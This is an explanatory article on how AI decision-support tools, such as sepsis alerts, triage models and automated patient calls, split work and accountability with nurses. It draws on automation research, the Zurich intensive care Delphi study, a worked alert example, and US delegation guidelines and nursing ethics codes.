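# How Work and Accountability Are Divided Between AI Decision Support and Nurses

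## What the tools do and what it means to assist or to take over

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, a risk score or a recommendation to help them make care decisions. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades, such as warnings that two drugs interact. Newer tools estimate which patients on a ward are likely to deteriorate soon, rank emergency department arrivals by urgency, or turn a bedside conversation into a draft note. A few tools phone patients without a nurse on the line. Limongi (2026), in *Deciding with the machine*, observes that nurses work with these systems more than any other health profession but are the least involved in designing them.

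Every such tool divides work between software and a nurse. Under *assistance*, the software informs or recommends, and the nurse decides. Under *delegated responsibility*, the software carries out a task or decides by default, and the nurse supervises, corrects it and handles the exceptions. Engineers use scales of automation to grade the many arrangements in between. A tool's name rarely indicates which arrangement a hospital has chosen, because the same sepsis model can be used to display a coloured number on a screen or to page the emergency team automatically.

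### The decisions of a shift

A hospital nurse begins a shift by taking over a group of patients from a colleague and working out who needs what first. Until the next handover, the nurse repeatedly assesses each patient, chooses whom to see next, judges when a change is serious enough to call a doctor, carries out orders for drugs and procedures, and records all of it. Software now exists for each of these tasks.

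Many of the tools support assessment. An early warning score estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate soon, using either fixed rules or a learned model. Fixed-rule scores add points for each vital sign outside its normal range, and a nurse can check the total by hand. A learned model uses far more of the health record, so its score can't be checked this way. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, Brydges gives the example of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which uses vital signs and laboratory results to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

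Other models predict falls and pressure injuries, which are skin damage from lying too long in one position. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Nursing Clinical Decision‐Making*, Cant, Ryan and Chugh (2026) examined sixteen earlier reviews of AI in nursing, one of which found that this kind of prediction was the most common research topic. In care homes, cameras can detect when a resident with dementia falls. For wound assessment, the nurse photographs the wound and the software proposes its type or stage, which influences the choice of treatment.

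Emergency nurses set priorities when patients arrive. Triage models predict whether a new patient will need admission or intensive care. Cant and colleagues report that these models predicted better when their data included nurses' clinical notes as well as the medical record. When a model uses those notes, its prediction is based partly on the nurse's own judgement, which matters for the division of work.

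On the wards, escalation tools show an alert when a patient's score crosses a threshold. Tools for carrying out orders include programs that compare each prescription with the patient's allergies and other drugs, and Brydges also describes an ultrasound device that guides a needle into a blood vessel. Language models are used for documentation. Ambient voice software records the talk at the bedside and enters a draft in the health record, while other tools summarise a long chart or draft a message to a family.

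The newest tools deal with patients directly. Agentic AI is software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal without approval of each step. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice system that telephones patients before a procedure. Over 1,606 calls to 1,431 patients, it gave approved instructions, collected answers, redialled when nobody picked up and passed worrying replies to a nurse. The system could not give medication advice, and a registered nurse had to review and sign off every call. This is delegated responsibility, whereas most of the other tools nurses use during a shift are, at least officially, assistance.

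### Who does it, who decides, who answers, who pays

Arguments about these tools go wrong because people use "responsible" to mean four different things. The first is performing the task. The second is decision authority, the recognised power to choose what is done for a patient, including the power to reject the software's recommendation. The third is accountability, the obligation to explain and answer for a decision and its outcome to an employer, a regulator or a court. The fourth is liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. Accountability and liability often fall on the same person, but a nurse may have to explain an error to a licensing board while the hospital's insurer pays for it.

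A sepsis alert shows how software can take over a task before it takes over the decision that follows. Suppose a hospital installs a model that recalculates every patient's risk through the night. The software has largely taken over the task of watching for sepsis, but the nurse still goes to the bedside when an alert appears and decides whether to call a doctor. A year later the hospital changes its protocol, so that an alert pages the emergency team and starts a standing set of sepsis orders unless the nurse cancels them within ten minutes. Much of the decision has now moved to the software too, because the default stands if the nurse is busy with two other patients and nobody cancels.

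If a patient without sepsis is given an antibiotic and reacts badly to it, or a patient with sepsis never triggers an alert, the hospital will ask the nurse for an explanation during its inquiry because it cannot get one from the model. A regulator can restrict the nurse's licence and a court can find the nurse negligent, but neither can do this to software.

The nurse is seldom the only one who could be blamed for a bad AI-assisted decision. George Demiris, Antonia Villarruel and Connie Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania's nursing school told Penn LDI, the university's health-policy institute, that responsibility is often spread across clinicians, institutions and developers, though organisations and clinicians remain responsible for the care. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, distinguishes between the clinician's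 duty to review the software's output, the hospital's duty to govern the software, the vendor's duty to keep it accurate, and legal liability. The studies it reviewed did not define any of these in enough detail.

Limongi objects to holding the professional who "should have verified" entirely liable when the system gives no real means of verifying. The objection is fair in principle, but it is unclear how often this happens on real wards. El Arab and colleagues searched for studies that had evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error and found none, so they describe the nurse who answers for what she could not control as a governance concern rather than a finding. They also caution that a nurse's signature on a call transcript shows only that a checkpoint exists. Whether the nurse had the time, information and practical power to stop the process has to be measured separately.

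### Delegation before software

The split between doing a task and answering for it existed in nursing before computers. Registered nurses delegate tasks to aides and other nurses every day, and the *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019) explain what happens to accountability when they do. The American Nurses Association (ANA) and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which brings together the American regulators, issued the guidelines jointly.

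The guidelines define delegation as letting someone perform a specific activity beyond their routine role. The delegating nurse keeps overall accountability for the patient, stays available, follows up afterwards and can take the task back at any time. The person who receives the task must be competent and accept it verbally, and is then responsible for doing it properly. Clinical reasoning and nursing judgement may not be delegated. The guidelines also set further conditions about the patient, the task and the supervision.

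Using decision-support software resembles delegating to an aide in that the task moves and the nurse stays accountable. Unlike an aide, however, a sepsis model cannot accept or refuse the work, or answer for it. Nurses also decide case by case whether to delegate, while a hospital usually installs a model for everybody at once. And some of the tools, especially triage models, produce something very close to the judgement that the guidelines forbid nurses to delegate. For this reason, El Arab and colleagues use "task allocation" rather than "delegation" when writing about software. *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing* summarises the ANA's position as being that AI may assist but not replace nursing judgement, and that nurses answer for the outcome.

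### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Whether nurses catch the software's mistakes depends a good deal on how people behave once a machine has given an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a wrong output, an error of *commission*, or to miss or fail to act on a problem because the software did not flag it, an error of *omission*. Psychologists studied it in aviation long before hospitals had learned models. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, reproduces the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as a shortcut in place of vigilant searching. Limongi gives an example of an error of omission, in which a novice nurse notices a patient getting subtly worse but puts off telling anyone because the system has flagged nothing.

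The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This was a simulation with radiologists and a high rate of wrong suggestions, so the percentages do not carry over to nurses on a ward, but experience alone seems unlikely to be a sufficient defence.

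The opposite failure, alert fatigue, is just as familiar. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* cites a sepsis model that raised alerts on nearly a fifth of hospital patients. Staff who see that many alerts learn to dismiss them by reflex, including the true ones.

Calibrated trust lies between excessive and insufficient trust, and means relying on the software more or less depending on how reliable it is in the case at hand. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision support, attributes automation bias to excessive trust and systematic dismissal of the software's output to insufficient trust. It treats separately the habit of taking a low score or the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong.

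Calibration is difficult even with a good model. One of the reviews that Cant and colleagues gathered pooled the results of models that predict delirium, a sudden confusion common in hospital patients. Sensitivity was 0.85, which means that the models flagged 85% of the patients who had delirium. Specificity was 0.80, which means that they correctly left 80% of the other patients unflagged. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have delirium. The model flags 85 of them and misses 15, and it also flags 180 of the 900 others. Only about one in three of its 265 alerts is correct, but 720 of the 735 patients it does not flag, or 98%, do not have delirium. A nurse who goes by daily experience will learn to discount the alerts and to rely on the absence of one, including for the 15 patients the model missed.

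An accuracy figure for the whole model is of limited use at the bedside. Limongi proposes that an alert show which variables triggered it and how uncertain the estimate is, so that the nurse can judge the alert.

### Wide use, thin evidence

Most American hospitals now run predictive models inside the health record, and many are adding generative AI. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5% of 2,174 surveyed hospitals had generative AI in the record in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

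How many nurses use AI depends on who asks:

- *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, a report of a survey by the website Nurse.org, gives 25%.
- EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* gives 44%, up from 15% a year earlier, from a survey of 2,240 American nurses by the recruitment company Incredible Health.
- McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* gives more than three quarters, of whom only a small minority are heavy users.

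The gap is too wide to be explained by sampling error. Some of it probably comes from what respondents count as "using AI", since one nurse may leave out a score that runs in the background and another may include a general chatbot. Decision support is a small part of the use that nurses do report. In the Incredible Health survey, 13% named it, compared with 37% for documentation. Incredible Health's *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026) found that only 8% of nurses had heard a clear AI plan for their role from their employer.

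There is little evidence that these tools improve nurses' decisions. The sixteen reviews in Cant and colleagues report on 965 primary studies, though a study that appears in two reviews may well be counted twice. Most of the studies describe building a tool or testing its accuracy on existing records. In one review of 93 studies, 55 concerned development and 28 testing, and only about a third involved nurses. In another review, 7% of 140 studies included real-world testing. Across all sixteen reviews, Cant and colleagues mention seven interventions with outcomes that concerned clinical decision-making. They also report a 12% improvement in nurses' decisions where models helped to detect disease, but this figure comes from a review of mostly cross-sectional studies, which cannot show what caused the improvement.

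The search for this review of reviews ended in November 2024, before most of the work on language models and agents. Later searches have found broadly similar evidence. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce* (Shaleah, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) covered studies up to February 2026 and included 38, of which two were randomised or quasi-experimental and 26 were cross-sectional or qualitative. El Arab and colleagues, who searched until September 2026, found 28 reports on agentic and related systems. Four of them evaluated live or prospectively assessed work with patients, and none of these measured deaths, illness or missed nursing care.

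### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments with written or simulated cases are the best way to find out whether wrong advice causes wrong decisions, because the researchers know the right answer and control what the software recommends. But participants have no real patient, no colleague to ask and no other alarms going off, and the researchers often plant more errors than a working tool would make.

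Trials and evaluations of systems in use involve real patients and real alarms, but it is hard to isolate the effect of the model. A hospital that installs one usually trains staff and rewrites protocols in the same month, so any change in outcomes can only be attributed to the combination. Many evaluations also lack a proper comparison. The evaluation of the pre-procedure calls had no group of patients whom nurses prepared in the usual way over the same period, so its estimate of time saved is uncertain.

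Interviews reveal reasons and workarounds that log files don't record, such as why a nurse dismissed an alert, but interviews with a few dozen volunteers cannot establish how common a view is. Surveys can, if the sample is sound, but they mostly measure stated opinion, and a nurse's stated willingness to use a tool may differ a good deal from measured use of it.

Workplace disputes and reported cases are the least systematic evidence. They over-represent failure, and the unions, employers and vendors who describe them have interests to defend. But they do show who was held accountable when a tool and a nurse disagreed, and formal studies have so far provided almost no evidence on this.

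## Ways of dividing a clinical task between software and nurse

The terms "assistance" and "delegated responsibility" show who makes the final decision, but not how the rest of the work is divided. A hospital that buys a model to predict deterioration must also decide who takes the vital signs, who interprets them, who chooses the response and who carries it out. The software can have a different share of each task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a scheme for describing these shares.

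### Four stages, each with its own level

The scheme follows the way a person handles information and splits a task into four stages:

- **Gathering information.** A bedside monitor records a heart rate, or a camera picks up a resident's fall.
- **Analysing it.** Software combines the measurements into an assessment, such as an early warning score.
- **Choosing.** Software proposes or selects a response, such as a blood test or a call to the doctor.
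- **Acting.** Software carries out the response, as an automated infusion pump does when it delivers a drug.

Each stage has its own level of automation. At the lowest level of the choosing stage, the person makes the decision alone. At a higher level, the software offers a selection of options. At a still higher level, it picks one and carries it out unless the person vetoes it, and at the highest, it decides and acts without asking anyone. The levels at different stages are largely independent, so a doctor can choose a treatment unaided after a fully automated diagnosis.

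The sepsis model described earlier shows why this is useful. When the model only displays a coloured number, gathering and analysing are highly automated, while choosing and acting are not automated at all. If the hospital then lets an alert start treatment unless the nurse cancels it, the automation of choosing rises to the veto level and acting becomes partly automated, even though the model and the first two stages have not changed.

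Delegation usually begins when the software's choices take effect unless someone intervenes. It can also begin much earlier, without anyone deciding to delegate. If nurses stop checking on quiet patients because a model is monitoring them, they have delegated the monitoring, even though they are still formally responsible for every decision and the tool is still classed as an aid under hospital policy.

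Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels of automation mainly by their effects on the person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision were secondary criteria. Hospitals tend to ask first how accurate a model is, which this scheme treats as secondary.

Laboratory experiments, many of them on simulated flying or process control, broadly support the idea that automation involves a trade-off. More automation improves performance and tends to reduce workload while it works, but when it fails, people who had more of it generally perform worse and understand less of what is happening. These problems seem most likely when automation goes beyond analysing information to selecting the action.

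It is less clear how well any of this predicts behaviour in a real workplace. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and they want researchers to move away from constrained, artificial situations. A nurse on a hospital ward works in a complex system, with several patients, constant interruptions and colleagues who may notice what she misses. The four stages describe a design well but are a weaker basis for predicting how many patients it will harm.

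### What supervising does to the supervisor

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why it is so hard to supervise a machine, drawing mainly on industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, and then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator must do this arbitrary set of tasks while also watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

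Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator changes a setting in a few smooth moves, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. He also has to step in after something has already gone wrong, when he lacks the extra skill and lighter workload he needs.

Bainbridge made the same argument about knowledge. People readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice does not replace this. She suspected that the automated plants of her day worked as well as they did because former manual operators were supervising them, and that later generations would lack those operators' skills. Supervisors also need to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators would come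 in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a supervisor who has to respond quickly to a failure does not have that time.

Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and someone then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge thought it a more serious problem that operators have to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, which she called "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operators do.

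Much of this also applies to nursing. A nurse who relies on alerts to find deteriorating patients gets less practice at finding them herself, yet she must still find the ones the model misses. A new nurse may never get that practice. Requiring a nurse to sign off each output resembles the log Bainbridge described, which operators could fill in without noticing the numbers they wrote.

Unlike a plant operator, who knows the process mostly through the same instruments the computer reads, a nurse may know things the model does not. At the bedside she can see that a patient has turned grey, or hear from a daughter that her father is not himself. Her check can therefore add information to the calculation, whereas the operator's could only repeat it. This holds only as long as she goes to the bedside for reasons other than an alert.

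Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. She also thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work at a pace and by methods the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest spending on training. A hospital that buys a very good model to save on experienced staff may therefore have to spend more on training.

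On a ward, the equivalent of hands-on control might be for nurses to record their own assessment before they open the score. Some evidence from health care suggests that the order of work matters. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of people and AI working together. Clinician and software together outperformed both the clinician alone and the software alone less often than the researchers had expected. Clinicians who considered the software's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams in which one party finished and handed over to the other. This comparison suggests that hospitals lose something when they have one party finish before the other starts, but it does not show whether nurses should commit to a judgement before seeing the score.

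Checking also takes time. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A nurse in Zurich made almost the same complaint four decades later.

### Which level for which task: the Zurich ratings

Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, tried to find the right division of labour for each main task in an intensive care unit. The three researchers work at ETH Zurich and the city's university hospital. From observation they drew up a list of six core tasks: monitoring patient data, documenting, analysing medical data, prescribing, diagnosing and interacting with patients. They then asked 19 data scientists from universities and medical technology companies to choose a level for each task on this scale:

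- **Level 1:** AI cannot significantly improve human performance.
- **Level 2:** AI improves human performance, but people are always needed.
- **Level 3:** AI could do the task alone, but human input makes it more reliable.
- **Level 4:** AI does the task reliably without human input, and people act as troubleshooters.

The data scientists took part in a Delphi survey, answering anonymously in three rounds. After each round they saw how the group had voted and why, and could change their answers. The researchers counted agreement above 70% as consensus. They also asked separately whether AI *should* be used for the task at all, taking ethical and social concerns into account.

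The researchers also interviewed 61 intensive care clinicians (36 nurses and 25 physicians) for 60 to 90 minutes each. The clinicians discussed the same six tasks but did not rate them, so all the percentages in the table come from the data scientists.

| Task | Data scientists' level | Agreement in last round | Data scientists in favour of using AI | Clinicians' view in interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
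| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 73% | 92% | Yes, if it does not need constant checking |
| Documenting | 3 | 90% | 100% | Yes, with staff checking for errors |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% | 92% | Yes, if staff decide whether to follow it |
| Prescribing | 2 | 90% | 92% | Yes, but it must not start treatment itself |
| Diagnosing | 2 | 90% | 53% | Yes, if staff keep the final decision |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90% | 0% | No |

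The levels fall in much the same order as the stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. Monitoring, which is mostly gathering information, gets level 4, analysis gets level 3, and prescribing, which is choosing, gets level 2. The data scientists gave both legal and technical reasons for stopping there. One pointed out that AI tools cannot take legal liability for a prescription, so a physician has to.

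The percentages may not be based on all 19 respondents. The paper reports two experts as 18.2%, which would mean that eleven people answered that question, since two out of 19 is 10.5%. Most of the other agreement figures are also close to multiples of one eleventh, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. A Delphi survey measures whether experts agree, and none of the respondents tested a level on a patient.

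Data scientists and clinicians disagreed most about diagnosis. Nearly half of the data scientists thought AI should not be used for it, even where it was technically feasible. Some cited bias and lack of transparency, while others feared that it would take away what makes someone a doctor. The clinicians all wanted the help, provided they kept the final decision, and none worried about losing status. They did not mention algorithmic bias, but they were concerned about standardisation. One nurse observed that a patient may feel fine with a blood pressure of 60 while another with the same reading is flat on the floor, and she did not want software that treated them alike.

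The two groups also disagree over monitoring, although the paper presents them as largely agreeing. A data scientist defended full automation by arguing that patients would not die if the system sometimes failed, which is a surprising assumption in intensive care. The clinicians supported automation only if the system was good enough that nobody had to watch it. The nurse who recalled Bainbridge's overloaded operators had found that staff still had to do the monitoring themselves, so AI had meant "a double effort" and less time for the patient.

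Both groups rejected AI for interacting with patients because they saw empathy and human contact as central to care. Some hospitals have still used it with less fragile patients, as in the automated calls before procedures, but those calls had a much narrower purpose than the clinicians had in mind.

The six tasks leave out a large part of nursing, including giving drugs, turning patients and adjusting equipment. Two of the six, prescribing and diagnosing, belong mainly to physicians. The paper also reports the views of nurses and physicians together, so readers cannot tell whether the 36 nurses wanted a different division from the 25 physicians.

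Bienefeld and colleagues derived a decision chart for hospitals from the results and earlier theory. If the software is nearly perfect and raises no ethical or social concern, they recommend level 4. If it is less reliable, they recommend level 2 or 3, provided that clinicians can interpret its output or someone else is accountable. If the software is neither reliable nor interpretable and clinicians remain accountable, they recommend staying at level 1 or not using it.

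This last rule is stricter than it looks, because learned models are often hard to interpret and the nurse usually remains accountable for acting on them. Under the chart, any such model that was also unreliable could not be used on the ward. The rule for level 4 is looser than the phrase "near perfect" suggests, because the paper uses it for any reliability at or above human level. A model that only matched the staff could therefore qualify for full automation even if nobody could interpret it.

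### Whether nurses would gain authority

*AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2025), by the same researchers, examines how these levels would change the job. Bienefeld observed five morning shifts of eight and a half hours in each of six intensive care units, and interviewed six head physicians, five head nurses and a head of nursing education. The team assessed the existing work against five characteristics of a good job, then estimated how each would change if hospitals adopted the levels from the earlier study.

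No AI was in use for this comparison, so the study's conclusions about AI are all forecasts. The figure of about 559 observed staff is probably a sum over shifts of 14 to 20 people, many of whom must have worked more than one shift. The study left out nurses in training, although Bainbridge's argument about skill applies most strongly to them.

For nurses, the forecast is mixed:

- **Autonomy** could rise from a low base, because nurses currently depend on physicians for any decision outside their own remit.
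- **Skill** could broaden if nurses used AI to analyse medical data, though experienced staff could lose skills they no longer use and younger staff might never build them.
- **Flexibility** could improve, since a nurse could leave the bedside for a while if software reliably monitored the patient. One head nurse described feeling tethered to the patient's bed all day.
- **Problem-solving** would shrink in monitoring, where nurses now do much of it, and might grow in data analysis.
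- **Variety**, together with the satisfaction of seeing a task through from start to finish, could fall significantly if software took over monitoring, documentation and analysis.

AI support could be used to give nurses more authority. The head of nursing education described nurses at the bedside who can see that a patient needs a drug but have to wait for a physician to decide. She would have liked them to be able to check with an AI immediately and be allowed to act. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that nurses could analyze more medical data and deliver certain kinds of treatment with AI support. They also think AI could help an experienced nurse who senses that a patient is about to get worse but hesitates to tell a physician. She could check her hunch against the data and speak up with more confidence.

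According to the paper, this arrangement would require transparent, predictable software that staff can control. Nurses would need different training, roles and career paths, and regulators and payers would have to change the rules on legal accountability and reimbursement. The paper also acknowledges that the present hierarchy of intensive care teams is an obstacle.

A nurse who sees a better prediction but still needs a physician's signature has more information and no more authority. She gains authority when the hospital or the law lets her act without that signature, and either could allow this for some treatments even without AI. The software makes the change easier to justify.

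In the example of the hunch, Bienefeld and colleagues expect the software to confirm or refute the nurse's suspicion. But if it finds nothing, a hesitant nurse has a new reason to keep quiet. This is how the novice in Limongi's example came to delay a warning about a patient who really was getting worse. If senior staff listen to nurses mainly when the software agrees with them, nurses' judgement could count for less than before. A hospital could guard against this with a rule that a nurse's concern is enough to call for help, whatever the score.

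The forecasts are also in tension. Automated monitoring is supposed to free nurses for more demanding analysis, but nurses learn to recognise deterioration by monitoring patients. The paper acknowledges this risk and cites aviation accidents in which pilots no longer understood what the automation was doing. It does not resolve how nurses would keep the skill to question an analysis after handing over the observation it is based on.

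### One alert, six arrangements

A worked example makes the stakes easier to see. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a group of wards has 1,000 patient-days (one patient in a bed for one day), and the patient deteriorates on 20 of them. An alert with 80% sensitivity flags 16 of the 20 and misses 4. Its specificity is 90%, so it also goes off on 98 of the 980 days without a deterioration. That makes 114 alerts, of which about one in seven is true. Assume for now that staff act on every alert, and that a nurse who checks a patient without the software detects 70% of deteriorations.

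| Arrangement | Nurse checks | Team call-outs triggered by software | Deteriorations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software, nurse checks everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 6 |
| Nurse checks everyone and also visits each alert | 1,114 | 0 | 1.2 |
| The same, but the alert's silence reassures her | 1,114 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Nurse visits only patients with an alert | 114 | 0 | 4 |
| Alert summons the response team, nurse checks everyone | 1,000 | 114 | 1.2 |
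| Alert summons the response team, nobody else checks | 0 | 114 | 4 |

The differences arise entirely from the four patients the model misses. If the nurse still examines everyone with full attention, she finds 70% of these four and misses 1.2 on average. If the absence of an alert makes her less suspicious and she finds only 35%, she misses 2.6. If she examines only patients with an alert, she misses all four. The number of missed patients therefore varies more than threefold across the rows that use the model, although its accuracy is the same in each.

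The safest arrangement also takes the most time. At ten minutes per check, the nurses spend about 186 hours on 1,114 checks, compared with 167 hours before the hospital bought the software and 19 hours if they visit only the alerts. The 1,000 routine checks find 2.8 patients whom the alert would have missed, or one for about every 60 hours of checking. Once the absence of an alert has made the nurses less attentive, the same checks find only 1.4, or one for about every 120 hours. A manager who looked only at those figures might well cancel the routine checks, although the software had made them less productive. Nurses also visit patients for many other reasons, so cancelling the checks would save less time than the calculation suggests.

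Sending the alert straight to the response team removes the risk that a busy nurse dismisses a true alert or reaches it late, but it also sends the team out for 98 false alerts. If three people spend 20 minutes on each call-out, the 114 call-outs take 114 staff-hours, mostly from people whom other patients may need. A nurse who checked first and correctly ruled out nine in ten of the false alerts would cut the call-outs to about 26, but would add some delay and occasionally dismiss a true alert. Sending alerts directly doesn't help the four patients without an alert, whose safety still depends on a nurse continuing to check them.

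With these numbers, even if the nurse visits only patients who trigger alerts, the ward misses fewer deteriorating patients than it did without software, because the alert is more sensitive than the nurse. This is an argument for delegation, but it depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If nurses on their own would have caught 85% of deteriorations, the ward used to miss three patients and now misses four. If tired staff ignore a quarter of the true alerts, the ward misses eight. The assumption that the nurse finds 70% of the model's misses may also be too high, since both can miss a patient whose vital signs look normal. If she finds only 40% of them, the best arrangement misses 2.4 patients instead of 1.2.

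Experiments have begun to measure how far a wrong prediction shifts nurses' decisions, and evaluations of working alert systems give some idea of real workloads. A hospital still needs its own figures, because its policy may keep nurses responsible for monitoring every patient, as in the second row of the table, while its staffing leaves them time only for the alerts, as in the fourth. The alert log won't show whether this is happening, because it records only how nurses respond when the software flags a patient. Someone has to review the records of patients who had no alert to find out how often nurses notice deterioration that the software misses.

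## Who answers for the decision under law and professional rules

Suppose a ward adopts the arrangement from the worked example in which nurses visit only patients with an alert, and a patient without one dies. Hospital policy may still have made the nurse responsible for monitoring every patient. Her employer, the state nursing board and a court would each judge her by different rules. Many of those rules date from when nurses shared their work with aides and simple machines, and some apply to learned models better than others.

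### The five rights of delegation

The American delegation guidelines from ANA and NCSBN list five rights that a nurse checks before delegating a task to an aide: the right task, circumstance, person, directions and communication, and supervision and evaluation. The guidelines apply where a state's nurse practice act, the law that defines what nurses may do, does not address delegation. They were written for delegation between people, but applying them to software shows which protections are lost when a model does the work.

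The *task* must fall within the aide's job description or the hospital's written policies, and it must not involve nursing judgement. A program that drafts notes can meet this condition if the nurse still judges whether the draft is right. A triage model that ranks patients by urgency probably can't.

The *circumstance* is right only if the patient is stable. If the patient's condition changes, the aide has to tell the nurse, who then reconsiders the delegation. An automated call to someone waiting at home for a routine procedure fits this requirement well, but a deterioration model does not, because the hospital installs it to find patients who are becoming unstable.

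When a nurse delegates a task to an aide, the nurse, the employer and the aide must all make sure that the aide has the necessary skills. A nurse can watch an aide take a blood pressure, but she can't measure how often a model misses sepsis on her ward. The hospital can measure this by testing the model on its own patients' records and repeating the test after each update. Employers already have a similar duty to validate an aide's competence for each delegated task and recheck it periodically.

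*Directions and communication* must go both ways. The nurse explains what to look for in this patient and when to report back, and the aide asks questions and agrees to take the task. An aide who does not feel competent should decline. A nurse usually cannot tell a model that one patient's blood pressure always runs low, and most models will produce a score even for a patient unlike any in their training data. Software can warn that data are missing, but this replaces only a small part of what an aide's refusal provides.

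For *supervision and evaluation*, the nurse has to monitor the work and check its outcome. With an alert model, that includes examining patients the model has not flagged, which is often work the hospital hoped the model would reduce.

Comparing software to an aide is most misleading about who answers for the task. Software has no licence and cannot accept or refuse a task, so the aide's share of the responsibility falls to nobody unless the hospital or the vendor agrees to take it. A nurse who thinks it unwise to delegate a task to an aide should do it herself, but she rarely has that choice with a hospital-wide model. She therefore tends to carry more of the accountability when supervising software than when supervising an aide, and has less say over the arrangement.

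The employer's duties transfer much better. Under the guidelines, a hospital names a nurse leader to decide, ideally with a committee, which tasks staff may delegate, to whom and when. Nurses report incidents to this leader, who reviews the process periodically. A hospital could let the same leader decide what an alert may trigger. Nurses would then have a say in the division of work before anything went wrong, and someone to tell when the model performed badly.

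### What the professional bodies expect

The ANA's 2025 Code of Ethics is stricter about software than the delegation guidelines are. Under *4.4 Assignment and Delegation*, nurses may delegate assessment and evaluation only to other qualified nurses, and should not knowingly delegate either to "any technology-based interface". An employer's policy does not relieve the nurse of responsibility for the decision to delegate.

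On a strict reading, a nurse who examines only the patients with an alert breaches the Code, because she has let the model assess the rest. The word "knowingly" could excuse a nurse who fell into this habit without noticing. It is a weaker defense for a nurse who knew what she was doing but had too many patients to examine them all. The Code also does not settle whether acting on a score counts as delegating an assessment or only as using information.

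ANA's *4.1 Responsibility and Accountability for Nursing Practice* treats technology as an adjunct to the nurse's knowledge and skill, and so holds nurses accountable for their practice even when a system fails. The institution may share responsibility in some circumstances, but the section does not specify which. The rule about failure predates most of the tools it now covers; ANA's 2022 position statement, *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, quotes the same sentence from the 2015 edition. The rule is harder to accept for risk scores than for infusion pumps, because a nurse can usually see or hear that a pump has stopped, but a wrong score looks the same as a right one.

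The 2022 statement also makes nurses who bring AI into their practice responsible for ensuring that it is valid, used appropriately and evaluated for reliability over time. A bedside nurse has neither the data nor the time for this. The ANA partly concedes this in the statement, acknowledging that trade secrets make it unrealistic to expect transparency from much health-record software and that many algorithms are too complex for the average person to understand. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the newer Code because it lists dispensing or titrating medication among the mechanical tasks that AI can help with or take over. Titrating means adjusting a dose to the patient's response, which requires an assessment.

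Other parts of the Code place more responsibility on the organisation. ANA's *4.2 Addressing Barriers to Exercising Nursing Practice Authority* includes AI among the things that can affect a nurse's authority, especially when an organisation adopts it without carefully considering possible harm. Under the Code, nurse leaders should also let nurses raise concerns, and even refuse an assignment they feel unprepared for, without fear of reprisal. An ethics code can't force an employer to comply, which is one reason unions have sought similar protection in contracts.

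The ANA has since acknowledged that the position is unclear. In April 2026 it brought together experts from practice, research, regulation and industry, who named unclear accountability and liability as a significant risk when AI influences care. *American Nurses Association Calls for Nurse-Led Guardrails on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) lists clear guardrails and a nursing AI playbook among the actions the experts want soon. Meanwhile, the ANA maintains in *Artificial intelligence is changing nursing. Nurses must shape what comes next* that nurses must remain the accountable decision-makers. It has therefore decided that nurses should answer for decisions before working out what they need in order to do so fairly. As a professional association, the ANA also can't suspend a nurse's licence, which state boards do under state law.

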